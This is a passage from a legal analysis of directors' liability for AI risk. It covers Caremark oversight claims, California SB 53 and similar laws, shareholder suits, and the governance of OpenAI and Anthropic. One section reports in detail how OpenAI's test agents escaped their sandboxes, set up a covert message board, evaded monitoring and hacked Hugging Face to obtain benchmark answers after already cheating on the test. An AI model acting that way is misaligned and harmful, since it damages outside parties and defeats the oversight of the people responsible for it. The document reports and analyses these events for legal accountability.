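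The author's argument that poor monitoring shows bad faith is less convincing. The author reasons that monitoring is expensive and experts are scarce, so a company that goes without it is making a rational economic choice, and the failure is therefore deliberate. But Chandler called weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk business judgment. Directors who considered the cost of better logs and decided against them may be in a stronger position than directors who never considered them.

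The author's case is stronger when someone told the directors that a design would make a system impossible to monitor, and they went ahead without requiring controls. In the author's view, a board whose lawyers never mentioned California's AI law has a governance problem but has not acted in bad faith. Awkwardly, this leaves directors who receive good advice more exposed to liability than directors who receive none. That might tempt a company's chief lawyer to say less, although a chief lawyer who is an officer also owes a duty of oversight.

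### How statutes narrow the gap

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. The laws' main duties apply to large developers, generally those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties delayed to 2028 |
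| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

The New York details and California's reporting deadline come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois deadlines and penalties come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Illinois was the first of the three states to require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

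The published framework, in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, matters most for directors. Before these laws, it was a voluntary promise, and a company that quietly dropped a test it had promised to run had not necessarily broken any law. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). An analysis for the California Legislature confirms that failing to comply can itself lead to a civil penalty. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

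SB 53 therefore binds a company to the framework it writes for itself. Suppose Alder's framework promises that testers will check every model for help with biological weapons before release, and a manager skips the check to meet a launch date. Alder has now violated SB 53. If it keeps telling the public that it follows its framework, it has probably violated the law a second time. Directors who learn of this and do nothing have knowingly let the company break the law, which supports an ordinary red-flag claim. If they never arranged to find out whether Alder follows its framework, a shareholder can bring a no-system claim about legal compliance, which works on either reading of *Marchand*.

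Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. A shareholder would instead sue the directors for breaching their duty to the company, and would use the SB 53 violation as evidence.

SB 53 also makes it harder for directors to remain ignorant. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and must brief officers and directors each quarter, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. The Illinois audits may have a larger effect. Auditors will have to assess a developer's internal controls as well as its compliance, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Publication would make it hard for a director to claim ignorance of a bad audit.

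Even when no law forbids a danger, a company's false statements about it may help shareholders bring an oversight claim. Arlen (2025), in *Directors’ Caremark Liability for Fraudulent Disclosures to Customers about the Company’s Cybersecurity*, accepts that inadequate cybersecurity usually breaks no law. But misleading customers about it can be unlawful, and Arlen argues that this can be the violation that an oversight claim requires. Shareholders might have a similar claim against the directors of an AI company that exaggerated its safety testing to customers.

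This helps shareholders less than it might seem. The Stanford author warns that a missed report to the state does not prove bad faith, and that SB 53 is only one factor in a case about what the directors knew. The developer also writes its own framework. A cautious lawyer will prefer a promise to test for biological risks in proportion to the circumstances over a promise to run a named test before every release, because the first is much harder to violate.

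The fines are also too small to matter much to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Legislators cut the maximum penalty in the California bill from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. To recover the much larger losses from a disaster, the shareholder would have to show that obeying the framework would have prevented it.

### A reckless decision that breaks no law

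Suppose Birch, the other invented company, wants to train a model that will help design its successors. Its framework requires a risk assessment but sets no limit on acceptable risk. The assessment gives a 2% chance that Birch will lose control of the model and cause mass deaths as a result. The directors read it, discuss it for a day, decide that a competitor will otherwise train such a model first, and approve the training run. Birch has made no false statement and has fully complied with its framework.

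These directors are probably safe from an oversight claim, even if a catastrophe occurs. They had a reporting system, it worked, and they made an informed decision about risk and return. A shareholder would have to persuade a court that their case matched Glasscock's extreme hypothetical, or that they were not really acting for the company.

The policy behind *Citigroup* fits this case badly. Chandler wanted directors to be free to take risks because investors profit from them, and Citigroup's shareholders had put their own money at stake. The people who would die if Birch lost control of its model never agreed to the risk and would get none of the profit. Birch's shareholders might even want the directors to take the risk, since shareholders can lose no more than they invested. But directors owe the duty of oversight to the company, so this is a better argument for legislation than for extending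 *Caremark*.

### Where shareholders find a violation

Shareholders have begun suing directors over AI, relying on older laws. On 11 November 2026 Phil Rosen, an Alphabet shareholder, filed a derivative suit in a federal court in California against thirteen directors and officers, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses them of "an unlawful business strategy". No court has tested the allegations, and Alphabet had not responded when Rijo wrote.

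The alleged violations concern copyright and biometric privacy. Rosen says Google trained its models on pirated collections of books and images, and on music taken from YouTube. He also says it extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech without the written consent that Illinois law requires. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports that he cites earlier lawsuits as red flags. Authors and artists had been suing Google over AI training since 2023, and the complaint says Google settled one biometric case for $100 million.

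These are better red flags than Krugman's warning about house prices, because they concern Google's own conduct. They still don't prove lawbreaking, since companies get sued for things they did not do and settle cases they might have won. Rosen also argues that Alphabet overpaid when it bought back $169.6 billion of its own shares, because investors did not know about the legal risk. Citigroup's shareholders made a similar claim about buybacks, and Chandler dismissed it.

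Other recent suits follow the same pattern. Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma pension fund has accused Alphabet's directors of ignoring years of privacy violations. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a suit claiming that Apple's directors and executives knowingly used copyrighted material to develop AI.

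Lawyers have obvious reasons to choose copyright and privacy cases, which involve a statute, identifiable victims and settlements that put a figure on the company's loss. Rosen wants the court to order better board oversight, but only of compliance with copyright and biometric law. Even if he won everything he asks for, the order would not require Alphabet's directors to hear about biological weapons.

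## When a warning counts: the OpenAI incident of July 2026

If a company has a safety committee, a shareholder who sues its directors over an AI disaster will usually have to show that they knowingly ignored a red flag, meaning a warning they had received. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Much is now public about what its engineers knew, but almost nothing about what its directors knew.

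### What makes a warning a red flag

Under Delaware law, a warning supports a claim against directors if it meets three conditions:

- It reached the directors.
- It showed that the company was breaking the law or, if courts accept that the duty extends this far, that serious harm was likely.
- The directors consciously disregarded it, meaning that they knew they ought to act and did not.

Many claims against directors fail because the warning never reached the board, as happened at the bank AmSouth. For many purposes the law treats a manager's knowledge as the company's, so a company can be liable for negligence even if its board has heard nothing. The law does not treat that knowledge as the directors' own, but a judge can infer that directors knew something if it was in their board papers or, as at the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, in public filings they signed.

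The warning also has to be fairly specific. Public predictions of a housing crash did not count against Citigroup's directors, but reports of rule-breaking in a clinical trial run by the drug developer Clovis did count against its board.

Conscious disregard is usually the hardest condition to prove. Directors who respond badly to a warning have probably only been careless, which is not enough to prove it. A shareholder has a better case if the directors did nothing at all, or accepted an assurance that they had good reason to doubt.

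### From the first message to the break-in

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments that should keep them off the internet unless a task calls for it. Most agents should also have no contact with one another. In spring 2026, many agents could reach the same internal server, which supplied them with software. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note on this server on 12 May, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, gradually turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to get onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.

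On 26 June agents taking a hacking test gained administrator rights over the server. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity on the research network. The staff who investigated traced the activity to the test and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents carried on until the server failed under the load late on 4 July. On 5 July responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know at this point that the message board existed, although responders had found it eight days earlier.

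By 8 July the agents were online again and had built a new message board. In their test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a plausible reason for their persistence: the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from those 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems, ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it.

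Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about unusual activity on OpenAI's network, where other agents had gained control of a research cluster. The next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When the investigators asked Hugging Face about the credentials, it became clear that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

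Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Reuters' sources gave a less favorable account, in which OpenAI noticed nothing until after someone had notified the FBI. Either way, the agents had been back on the internet for twelve days before OpenAI linked them to the attack.

OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). But OpenAI had asked the groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the weeks in May and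 June when staff saw the first signs, and those weeks matter most to a claim about ignored warnings.

### What engineers, executives and directors knew

The engineers had the most specific information. They had seen the message board twice before the attack, and one team had seen agents on the internet. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

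On 29 September the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives a broader warning months before the attack. They were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. This account relies on Business Standard's republication of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). As reported, the emails concerned poor monitoring, not agents that had already escaped.

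It matters which executives received the warnings. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times story, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made most everyday security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. Altman was the only executive on the Foundation's board when OpenAI reorganised in 2025, so an email to him would have reached a director, but one to Stuckey might not have. A spokesman told the Times that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

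Very little is public about the other directors. On 24 July OpenAI told journalists that it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), so the committee presumably knew about the attack by then. According to OpenAI's technical report, the response teams reported regularly to "executive leadership". The report mentions the committee only as the body that provides board-level oversight. The public record does not show whether any committee member had heard before 20 July about the message board, the June alarm, the server's failure or the employees' emails.

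### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in a state court in San Francisco. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law of misleading its users and the public by assuring them that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He also argues that testing dangerous models in a flawed environment is a public nuisance, meaning roughly that it endangers the community at large.

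Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its internal policies. He says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack days later, which he treats as evidence of serious gaps in its monitoring. According to OpenAI's published timeline, its own alarm on 19 July came before Hugging Face's report, but that alarm concerned OpenAI's network, and the link to the attack emerged only after the two companies spoke.

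Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Earlier cases involved the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. Agents also reached some organisations' employee records, including names, birth dates and addresses. The total of more than 80 is hard to interpret because a brief, harmless escape would presumably count the same as a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide the details needed to tell them apart, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

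OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The company cited its technical report, the outside investigation, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, repayment of money that people lost, and a penalty from each defendant of $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if each of 80 losses of control were one violation, or $2.5 billion if the court counted one for each of a million misled users.

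Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies.

California's case does not test the directors' fiduciary duties. Directors owe the duty of oversight to their company, whereas Bonta is suing on the public's behalf over what the companies did to the public. He could win without proving that any director knew anything. The complaint names no director as a defendant, though it lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common placeholder in California lawsuits that lets a plaintiff add people later. A director added this way would still not face a fiduciary claim.

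The case could help a shareholder indirectly. If Bonta proves that OpenAI broke the law, the shareholder will have the violation that was missing in the SolarWinds case. Evidence from the case may also show when the directors first heard about the agents.

### A shareholder's claim over the July attack

Suppose an investor in OpenAI Group PBC brings a derivative suit over the attack on Hugging Face. A claim that the board had no reporting system would probably fail because the Safety and Security Committee exists, so the investor argues instead that the board ignored red flags.

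This investor has some better facts than the shareholders in earlier cases had. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, so its directors could not blame outside criminals as SolarWinds' directors did. There was also time to act. Staff had seen the agents on the internet more than six weeks before the break-in, and OpenAI restarted the tests only a day before the agents got back online.

OpenAI has also made causation easier to prove. Boeing's shareholders would have struggled to show that a better reporting system would have prevented their loss. But OpenAI has written that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The two employees had complained about inadequate monitoring. If a director saw that complaint and dismissed it, OpenAI's own account suggests that acting on it could have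 prevented the attack.

The investor's main difficulty is showing that any director did see it. A request for board records would have to answer questions such as these:

- Did anyone tell the committee in May or June that agents were exchanging messages and going online?
- Did Altman or any other director receive the employees' emails, or hear about them?
- Did the directors know by 7 July that agents had taken over a server, and did they discuss whether to resume testing?
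- If they asked whether the agents were contained, what did management answer?

One informed director would not be enough, because the demand requirement blocks the suit unless at least half of the board is compromised. An email that only Altman read would leave the other directors free to decide whether to sue, unless they lacked independence from him. The committee also belongs to the Foundation's board, while the investor is suing the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. A warning to the committee would count against those directors only if they were also on the committee or if it had passed the warning on to them.

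The investor might also struggle to identify a violation of law. Breaking into someone else's computers is ordinarily a crime, but computer-crime laws generally require a person to act knowingly, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have chosen to attack Hugging Face. Misleading statements about testing would be a more promising violation to allege, but the relevant red flag would then be a warning to the directors that the statements were false.

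Finally, the investor has to show that the company lost money. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, but it had to investigate, rebuild systems and delay some training, and it may owe penalties to California. Even if these costs are large in ordinary terms, they could be small for OpenAI.

On the facts now public, a judge would probably dismiss this suit. A claim against the executives who received the warning emails might be stronger, since officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, as the *McDonald's* decision established. The investor would still have to prove bad faith, and a board that was not itself compromised could decide not to pursue the claim.

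### Why a later incident would be easier to plead

Suppose OpenAI's agents escape again in spring 2027 and cost the company $3 billion. It would now be much easier for the investor to prove that directors knew of the earlier warnings, because those that didn't reach the board in 2026 have since become public. The table gives the date by which a director could hardly deny having heard about each warning.

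| Warning | Who had it first | Public by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents exchanged messages and went online, late May | An internal team | 26 August 2026 |
| Alarm on 27 June | Security responders | 26 August 2026 |
| Agents took over a server, found on 5 July | Incident responders | 26 August 2026 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's investigators | 21 July 2026 |
| Employees' emails about monitoring | Top executives | 29 September 2026 |
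| More than 80 losses of control | OpenAI; the total then went to Bonta's office | 16 November 2026 |

The Hugging Face attack would play the same part in this suit as the Lion Air crash did in the Boeing case. It is a very clear red flag for the next attack, though it cannot be one for itself. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Fifteen states have demanded explanations from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A director would find it difficult to claim in 2027 that an escape by test agents was unimaginable.

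For this purpose, a later incident is one that happened after the Hugging Face attack, regardless of when it was discovered. Some of the cases that emerged after July are excluded because they concern things agents had done earlier, which the directors could not have prevented by responding to the attack.

Conscious disregard would still be difficult to prove, because OpenAI responded to the attack. It stopped training and running the model mainly responsible, restricted its agents' access to the internet and greatly expanded its monitoring. The new system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Directors who supervised these changes have not ignored the warning, even if the changes later prove inadequate. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, argued in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026)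 that management should go and that the board "should be held liable" if it does nothing. Delaware law does not require a board to dismiss anyone, but a board that did nothing after September would be at serious risk of liability if a second attack followed.

The investor would therefore look for something more specific, such as a report to the directors in January 2027 that the new monitoring still missed some of the tests. OpenAI's reforms may not produce such a report. In its incident response plan, OpenAI promises clearer rules on which teams must take part and who may stop a test, but sets no threshold for telling the directors. If the staff on call do not pass on another alarm, the directors might again be able to say truthfully that nobody told them. But after July 2026, a judge would be more likely to ask why they had not insisted on being told.

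### Whether a director's own estimate counts as knowledge

Shareholders usually have to infer from minutes and board papers what directors knew, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published his own view of the danger on 9 September 2026, the day he announced that he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that he expects the danger to grow, to nearly 6% a year in the second and third years if the first passes safely. He added that most people could die if humans permanently lost control of a superintelligent system, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

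Christiano joined too late to be responsible for July. But if he were a defendant in the suit over the 2027 escape, the investor could argue that he knew about the danger, since he had published an estimate of its probability, and that he had written that his own company was not doing enough. Directors rarely leave such clear evidence of what they believe. The other directors presumably read the statement, or at least heard about it, and would have trouble calling loss of control far-fetched when a colleague on the safety committee put the chance at one in twenty-five within a year. Bonta already seems to see the statement's value, because his complaint contains a sentence identical to one in it, about the risk of losing control "in the very near term", which he attributes to current and former OpenAI employees.

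Christiano's lawyers would answer that his estimate is a forecast, not a red flag. It concerns AI development in general and identifies no violation or failed safeguard at OpenAI, which makes it more like the predictions of a housing crash before Citigroup's losses. He described the figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model, and wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's practices in particular. He also said he was joining to help reduce the risk, which is close to the opposite of consciously disregarding it. The estimate also does not show bad faith, since someone can believe a business is extremely dangerous and still supervise it conscientiously.

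The defence has the better argument if the estimate is the only evidence. Treating it as a red flag would also give every director a reason to keep such estimates private, and the public would then know less about what the people overseeing AI companies believe. But the estimate could matter a great deal alongside a specific warning. If the committee let the tests continue without asking questions after receiving a report that agents had again escaped their sandboxes, a director with no technical background might plausibly say that the report had seemed minor, but Christiano could not.

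## Whose interests the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic must serve

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duties to the company, so they can weigh the deaths of people outside it mainly by how much those deaths would harm the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose a legal form that requires directors to give some weight to the interests of those people. OpenAI has also agreed that its directors will ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions, but very few people can enforce either this agreement or the legal requirement.

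### The ordinary company

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to widen directors' duties by suing Mark Zuckerberg and the rest of Meta's board. Institutions with investments across the economy own about three quarters of Meta's publicly traded shares. If Meta earns more by damaging other businesses, these investors gain on their Meta shares but lose on their other investments. McRitchie argued that directors owe their duties to shareholders as diversified investors, and so must run Meta in the way that is best for the economy as a whole.

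He relied on press reports about internal documents that a whistleblower had disclosed. According to one, Meta's own research found that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. According to another, staff warned that a change to Facebook's algorithm had made it "an angrier place", and Zuckerberg refused fixes that would have reduced engagement.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024), the judge who had also decided the *McDonald's* case, assumed that the allegations were true and still dismissed the suit. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, a point he thought so basic that no Delaware court had felt the need to state it.

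Suppose a pension fund has $1 billion in a frontier AI company and $99 billion in other investments. Releasing a new model would raise the AI company's value by 10%, but it carries a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out the company and halves the value of the other investments. On average, the fund would gain about $89 million on the AI company and lose $495 million elsewhere, but after *McRitchie*, the directors need to consider only the $89 million.

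Laster believed that Delaware Supreme Court precedent left him no choice, and he also doubted that McRitchie's rule would work well. An investor who owns every company in an industry profits if they all produce less and charge more, so directors who served such investors might harm consumers. He thought Delaware was poorly placed to regulate harm to outsiders anyway, since companies that disliked its rules could incorporate in another state.

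Directors may not have their company break the law for profit, even when the fine would cost less than compliance. Laster wrote that the opposite view "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law". But the directors of Alphabet and Meta, both ordinary corporations, do not breach their duties merely by lawfully exposing the public to danger. They may spend money on AI safety, and a court will rarely question the spending if they can connect it to the company's long-term value.

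Laster did leave companies a way to adopt McRitchie's idea voluntarily. A company's charter can narrow its purpose or limit its directors' powers, and he drafted a sample clause that would forbid the company from profiting at the economy's expense. Delaware law thus permits such limits but doesn't require them, as summarized in the title of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024).

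### What a public benefit corporation changes

Delaware also offers an alternative, the public benefit corporation (PBC). Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter, but assigns no weights to the three. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference to Ortutay with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

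Section 365 protects directors who do the balancing. A decision satisfies their duties if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if it was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Almost any decision that a board has seriously discussed will pass this test. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by directors without a conflict does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, so the standard charter clause shields them from damages.

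The statute also gives no remedy to the people whose interests directors must consider. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, but that does not give members of the public a right to sue its directors for failing to do so.

That leaves shareholders, who can sue to enforce the balance under section 367 only if they own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, owning $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. At a company worth $1 trillion, 2% would cost $20 billion, so Anthropic's listing in November made these suits possible for far more investors. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders need the full 2%.

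### A delayed model and a released one

Suppose a PBC called Cedar has publicly traded shares, the standard charter clause, and a stated public benefit of developing AI safely. Cedar has finished a model that would earn $4 billion in its first six months, but the company's testers disagree about whether the model could help an amateur make a pathogen.

In one version of events, the board reads the test results, hears both sides and delays the release for six months. The share price falls, and an investor with $2 million in shares sues, claiming the directors gave too little weight to shareholders' money. The claim will almost certainly fail, because the directors informed themselves, had no conflict, and made a decision that a sensible person could easily approve. An ordinary company's directors would probably win too, but they would have to defend the delay as good for the company in the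 long run. Cedar's directors could admit that they delayed the model to protect the public and that shareholders would never recover the loss.

Suppose instead that the board considers the same results and arguments but releases the model. Someone uses it to make a pathogen, and two hundred people die. Their families can sue Cedar for negligence, as they could sue any company, but they cannot sue the directors for failing to balance competing interests. The investor can sue the directors for that, this time claiming that they gave too little weight to the public. That claim will probably fail as well, because a sensible person might have approved the release if the testers' doubts were modest.

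The statute therefore protects a cautious board and a risk-taking one about equally. The shareholders who can sue are also more likely to complain about caution than about risk-taking, because they would notice the missing $4 billion at once but might never notice a danger that the delay averted.

A shareholder has a better argument if Cedar's directors released the model without looking at the test results, because the statutory protection covers only informed decisions. The charter clause would still normally rule out damages for failing to balance interests, but the shareholder could ask for a court order or bring a Caremark claim instead. The Caremark duty comes from case law, so the $2 million minimum probably does not apply and a shareholder with a single share could sue. The claim would face the usual difficulties, including doubt about whether the duty covers dangerous but lawful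 activity. Cedar's charter might help the shareholder a little, since directors who have promised safe AI could hardly argue that safety was a side issue for the business.

### OpenAI's mission-only clause

OpenAI Group PBC has a stricter rule. Under a charter clause, its directors may consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security issues", and must disregard shareholders' financial interests and everything else. The clause also covers decisions by members of the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. It is one of the commitments that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before agreeing not to object to OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded these commitments in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI's nonprofit.

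If Cedar had this clause, its directors would have to ignore shareholders' interest in the $4 billion, but they would not necessarily be cautious. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, a future AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity. A director might sincerely believe that releasing a powerful model serves this mission because the model will speed up medical research, or because humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors.

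Money could also influence the decision indirectly. Directors might argue that OpenAI needs revenue to pay for its mission, which is not quite the same as serving shareholders' financial interests. A court would find it hard to tell whether that was their real reason.

The clause's scope is also uncertain. A launch date, a testing budget and a military contract all involve safety to some extent, and directors can't tell what they may consider until they know whether the clause applies. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

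### Who can enforce OpenAI's promise

The memorandum is between California's attorney general and the nonprofit, and their disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. It gives members of the public no right to sue.

The attorney general has some ways to check whether OpenAI is keeping its promises. The company must publish an annual report on its mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the change. The list of changes that require notice does not expressly include removing the mission-only clause, but doing so would still breach the memorandum, which can end only if both sides agree in writing.

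Delaware's attorney general is the other public enforcer. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Only Delaware voters elect the attorney general, and the state has about a million people.

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, could act faster than either official. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its 26% of the shares meets the 2% requirement for a balancing suit. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be removing or suing themselves. The memorandum addresses this by requiring annual training, which the company's own compliance chief helps to provide, on directors' separate duties to the two organisations.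 It also requires at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only such director until Paul Christiano joined in September 2026.

OpenAI's investors are the least likely to act, since they would be suing to make directors pay less attention to shareholders. An investor might still sue after a disaster had destroyed much of the company's value. The investor could argue that the 2% minimum shareholding for balancing suits does not apply because the clause replaces balancing, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

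Critics have a mixed view of how OpenAI has behaved so far. Not For Private Gain calls the mission-only rule the most important concession, and quotes Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Kolter said that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power, although the public does not know which models it delayed or why.

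The group is more troubled by the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July, three days after its agents had crashed an internal server, and the group argues that this decision raises doubts about whether the company was considering only its mission. The doubt is reasonable, but the clause covers decisions by directors, and the public record does not show that any director took part in this one. If staff restarted the tests without asking the board, the clause may not have applied.

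The group also worries about outside ties. Two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, who considers the final settlement stronger than earlier proposals but thinks directors who sit on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation needs its stake, worth close to $200 billion, for its charitable work, so its directors could care a great deal about OpenAI's share price without any personal greed.

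### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic relies more on control over who its directors are than on a special rule for them. In its October filing, Anthropic describes its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses most of the directors, who must weigh that purpose against the other interests.

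Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* justifies the trust by arguing that every important mechanism of accountability in company law pushes directors toward shareholders' financial interests, while a dangerous technology can do huge harm to people outside the company. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust has five seats, one of them empty, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

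Anthropic has divided its shares into five classes to separate votes from money:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
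| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

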